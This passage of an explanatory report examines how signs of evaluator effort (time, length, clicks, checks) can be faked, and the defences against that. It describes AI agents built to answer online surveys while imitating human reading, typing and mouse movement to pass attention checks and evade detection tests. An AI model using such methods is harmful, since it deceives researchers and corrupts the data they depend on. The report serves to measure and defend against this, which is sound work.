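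Both schemes differ from Dasgupta and Ghosh's, and the workers had little time to discover a shared shortcut or collude. Evaluators who do the same job for months have more opportunity to do so. An organisation that pays them for agreement should therefore check some of the answers they agree on against verified answers, especially on items where the easy answer is wrong.

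## How can effort signals be gamed?

Most of the correlations between effort and accuracy come from people who had little to gain by appearing to work hard. When pay or continued work depends on time spent, words written or clicks made, careless evaluators have a reason to increase these measures without judging carefully, and the correlations may disappear.

### What faking costs

Suppose an organisation pays 50 cents extra for each report on which an evaluator shows some sign of effort. Careful evaluators show it anyway in the course of their work. If a careless evaluator would need 80 cents' worth of time to fake it, she won't bother, and the organisation can still tell careful evaluators from careless ones. If she can fake it in 10 cents' worth of time, everyone will show it and the organisation will learn nothing from it.

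A signal that takes everyone some effort can also stay informative, as long as it takes careless evaluators more effort and the reward is worth that effort only to careful ones. For example, someone who has read a report might need one minute to name its weakest claim and say why, while someone who hasn't might need four. If their time is worth 20 cents a minute, the explanation takes 20 cents' worth of the reader's time and 80 cents' worth of the other person's. A 50-cent reward attracts only the reader, but a one-dollar reward attracts both, so a larger bonus can make the signal uninformative. Filters create the same incentive as bonuses if people lose pay when the filter rejects their work.

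| Effort signal | What it costs a careless evaluator to fake |
|---|---|
| Time on task | Little, if she can do something else while the clock runs |
| Length of explanation | Once the time to write it, now seconds with a language model |
| Activity traces | Little for totals such as clicks, more for a plausible pattern on every item |
| Number of checks | Little if any check counts, more if it has to produce relevant evidence |

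Careless people may even give up less than careful ones to log ten minutes on a report, because they can leave it open and do other paid work, while a careful reader gives it her full attention.

Activity traces are harder to fake when they cover each item separately, because a worker's totals can look normal even if a tool completed some of the items, as Pei and colleagues point out.

Counting checks has a similar weakness, since a programmer can rerun a supplied example many times without testing anything new. Paying only for checks that find an error would remove that temptation but reward false alarms.

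### When careless workers wait out the clock

In the 1,000-label example, a speed cut-off removed 80 percent of the 100 careless labels and 5 percent of the 900 careful ones. Suppose most careless workers learn to wait before clicking, so the cut-off catches only 10 percent of the careless labels.

| | Before they learn to wait | After |
|---|---|---|
| Careless labels discarded | 80 | 10 |
| Careful labels discarded | 45 | 45 |
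| Accuracy of the discarded labels | 64% | 83% |
| Accuracy of the remaining labels | 89% | 86% |

Accuracy is about the same as it was without a filter, but the organisation still loses 45 careful labels. Using the cut-off to choose which items to review again also no longer helps much, since replacing the 55 flagged labels with careful ones raises accuracy only from 86.0 to 86.4 percent.

The organisation might not notice the problem, because average times go up and flagged labels fall by more than half, which could look as if people had become more careful. The cut-off also gives honest experts who work quickly a reason to wait, so it can waste their time too.

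### Crowd workers with chatbots

Language models have made written signs of effort much easier to produce. An early measurement came from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023 they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise the abstracts of medical papers, then trained a classifier to recognise summaries by ChatGPT. It labelled 33 to 46 percent of the workers' 46 summaries as AI-made, depending on the confidence threshold.

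The classifier had been right on 99 percent of test summaries, and it labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. But the sample was small, so the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 20 to 61 percent, the range covered by the two estimates' confidence intervals.

A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers on the research recruitment platform Prolific had used a language model for the same task. Summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-made kept 40 percent of the abstracts' key terms, while those it labelled as human kept 31 percent. The AI-made summaries were better by this measure, but they no longer showed how people summarise. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all use of AI as cheating.

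Later estimates of AI use vary widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025. They flagged participants who said they had used AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk, though it is unknown how many of the flags were correct.

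| | Suspected AI users | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median time on the survey | 10.1 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Median length of an open-ended answer | 31 words | 12 words |
| Average mouse clicks | 72 | 69 |
| Passed a reading comprehension question | 67% | 91% |

The suspected AI users looked at least as diligent as everyone else by time, length or clicks, but more of them failed a simple question about what they had just read. The difference in time was not statistically significant. The published rates imply that about 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the table partly compares the two platforms. Still, a rule that removed the fastest participants would have missed many of the suspected users.

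Researchers often judge whether workers used a language model from little more than an impression. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey in which 44 researchers had noticed workers using language models. Most had relied on an AI-like writing style, and only five had used detection software.

### Survey respondents that aren't people

An evaluator may also leave the whole job to software. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) introduces a program that answers online surveys by itself. It keeps to an invented persona, keeps track of its earlier answers and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing. In 6,000 trials, it passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Each fake response cost about five cents, according to Dartmouth's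 *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). At that price, faking responses would be profitable even on surveys that pay very little.

This shows that such gaming is possible, but not how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that it is easier for an agent to answer a survey from a link than to stay active on a managed platform, where it also needs a credible account history and the platform can compare its behaviour across many surveys. Two of these critics have worked for or advised Prolific, which has an interest in the answer.

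A study funded by Prolific found likely AI text in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16 percent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk (Retraction Watch, *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026). The study's detector had correctly classified 125 AI-completed surveys and 124 human ones. Westwood objects that outside researchers can't test the detector.

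The most informative measurement comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to learn how often humans fail them. Some tests were useless because many people failed them. The researchers kept five that worked, including one based on typing patterns, and counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as possible AI.

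| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Four other platforms | 8.6% to 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |
| AI agents built by experts who didn't know the tests | 100% |

Some of the online failures may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers, so these figures are not direct counts of AI agents. Mechanical Turk has since announced that it would stop accepting new customers from the end of July 2026.

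Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert to build an agent with full knowledge of the tests and a chance to practise on the survey. The agent passed all four tests it attempted, and the expert left out the fifth to avoid breaking web browsers' terms of use. But the agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

Faking was therefore possible but unprofitable, and a signal stays informative only while faking it is unprofitable. This may not last, because the running cost would only have to fall by 84 percent for the agent to break even. The survey also paid poorly. If an agent could fake a $50 expert review for the same $6.23, faking would already be profitable.

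### AI-written peer reviews

Detection software suggests that AI now writes many expert reviews. Pangram, a company that sells such software, analysed the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. It classified 21 percent of them, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Pangram ran the software on reviews from 2022 and reported no cases in which the software confused fully human and fully AI-generated text.

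*Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its own detector with Pangram's on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's classified 24 percent of the reviews as AI-generated, while the new detector classified 5 percent as AI-generated and 61 percent as human reviews refined by AI. There was no ground truth to show which was closer. The detectors disagreed mainly about mixed cases, which matter for measuring effort because a reviewer who asks a chatbot to polish her notes has done far more work than one who has the chatbot assess the paper.

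Some outside evidence supports Pangram's labels. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 reviews that the papers' authors had publicly accused of being AI-generated, and Pangram had flagged 50 of them as fully AI-generated. But these reviews were suspicious enough to provoke a complaint, so they are weak evidence about less obvious cases.

Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram found fully AI-generated reviews were longer than human ones and gave slightly higher scores (4.4 against 4.1). Readers tend to prefer padded reviews, so a reviewer can use AI to make a review look more thorough with almost no work.

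A review written by AI may still be good. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, though two earlier comparisons they cite disagree with each other. If AI reviews are better, length and polish may still correlate with quality, but they no longer show how hard the person worked. This matters to an organisation that wants a human check on an AI system, because an evaluator who passes the job to an AI similar to the one being checked may repeat the errors she was supposed to catch.

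### How effort cues sway judges

An organisation might show signs of effort to the people who judge the work and let them decide how much weight to give those signs. *Novices Who Focused or Experts Who Didn’t?* (Wu and Bailey, 2016) tested how this affects ratings. Wu and Bailey asked 2,700 people on Mechanical Turk to rate feedback on a college's home page from 1 to 5. Some raters also read that the person who wrote the feedback had invested "minimal" or "significant" effort, or had minimal or significant knowledge of design. The researchers assigned these descriptions at random, regardless of the writer's actual effort or knowledge.

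| What raters read about the writer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.49 |
| Significant effort | 3.43 |
| Minimal effort | 2.89 |
| Minimal knowledge | 2.99 |
| Minimal effort and minimal knowledge | 2.74 |

Raters scored the same feedback 0.6 points lower when told that the writer had made little effort, about the same drop as when told that the writer knew little about design. Telling them that the writer had worked hard made no clear difference. They may have assumed reasonable effort unless told otherwise.

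If this carries over to oversight, evaluators gain most by not looking lazy. A fast expert recorded as making "minimal effort" could lose influence even when she is right. However, the raters had no stake in the feedback, and a designer who had to act on it might have paid more attention to the content.

Wu and Bailey then tried to measure effort automatically. Three judges watched replays of 180 people writing feedback, with every typed letter replaced by an "x", and rated how hard each person had worked. A model trained on the activity traces matched the judges' division into high and low effort 92 percent of the time. Word count was the most useful predictor, and total time came third. The time people spent looking at the design before their first action contributed nothing. The model therefore predicts how hard someone appears to have worked, and it relies most on word count, which people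 can now increase easily with a language model.

### Secrets, audits and reading questions

Keeping the tests secret makes faking harder. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the tests caught all six agents built by experts who didn't know what the tests were, while the expert who did know escaped detection. The researchers recommend varying the tests and developing new ones.

People can learn to recognize attention checks, however. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* cites evidence that common checks have become less effective because so many studies use them. One response is to draw different questions for different people so that nobody can learn a fixed set of answers, as in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*

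An organisation can record how long evaluators spend on each task without rewarding them for it. If it uses these times only to find out which tasks are hard, nobody gains by idling. But it then can't use time to set pay or filter labels. Using time to choose which items get a second look is a compromise, since an evaluator who inflates their time avoids extra checks but earns no bonus.

Random audits check the answer, so faking effort doesn't help an evaluator pass them. Suppose guessing saves an evaluator 10 cents' worth of time per item and makes her right half the time, while careful work would make her right 90 percent of the time. If the organisation checks 5 percent of items against ground truth, guessing adds an average of 0.02 detected mistakes per item (0.05 × 0.4). The penalty for each detected mistake must then exceed $5 to make careful work worthwhile for her. If the organisation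 audits 20 percent of items, the penalty only has to exceed $1.25.

Under either scheme, careful evaluators also lose an average of 2.5 cents per item to honest mistakes, which their basic pay would have to cover. Large penalties may be hard to collect from people who earn little or can leave. Audits also need ground truth, which many oversight tasks lack.

ICLR's response to AI-written reviews focuses partly on errors that someone can verify without knowing how the reviewer worked. According to a statement quoted in *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, reviewers can face penalties, including rejection of their own papers, for false claims and invented references. The policy also covers "signs of careless LLM use", which are harder to establish.

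A third defence is to ask a question that only someone who had read the material could answer. Such questions still catch people who click without reading, as the drone survey found. But all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered the comprehension question correctly, and Westwood's program could answer questions about a short story it had just processed. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* argues that older checks were designed for inattentive people, not for opponents who adapt. Even when a person has read the text, a correct answer shows only that they understood it, which isn't enough to judge whether it is true.

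Making AI harder to use can backfire. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked Prolific workers directly not to use language models and showed the text as an image, estimated use fell from 28 to 16 percent. But among summaries classified as human, those by workers who had received the direct request kept fewer key terms. Blocking copy and paste also removes one of the best clues that someone used AI. When Mechanical Turk participants in Xu and Malkin's survey couldn't paste, 29 percent gave plainly poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

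### Privacy and honest workers

Closer monitoring would make some faking harder, but it also affects honest evaluators. A complete record of typing, clicks and pauses reveals much more about them than whether they read a report. Evaluators who know that software evaluates every pause may also try to produce a good record instead of doing the task well, and they may reasonably feel that the organisation doesn't trust them.

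Mistaken accusations are a particular problem when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 respondents are AI agents and a test catches all 10. If it also flags 2.4 percent of humans, as the tests by Zhang and colleagues did, that adds about 24 people, so seven in ten flags are mistaken. In the 1,000-label example, careful workers' share of discarded labels rises from 36 to 82 percent once careless workers learn to wait.

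Wu and Bailey acknowledge the privacy concern but reply that records of effort can help workers. The records could support bonuses, help workers build a reputation that leads to better pay, or show that a task is badly designed when many people put in little effort. Wu and Bailey didn't test these benefits. Participants also didn't know their activity was being logged, so the study can't show how they would have felt about it.

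An organisation can limit what it collects and how it uses the records. Xu and Malkin told participants beforehand that they would record typing, clicks and mouse movements, and paid everyone, including those they suspected of using AI. They could still identify suspicious copying and pasting. An organisation can similarly disclose what it logs without revealing which patterns trigger a check, and let people explain flagged behaviour before it affects their pay. The case for detailed monitoring is weakest where ground truth exists, because random audits don't require a record of how anyone worked.
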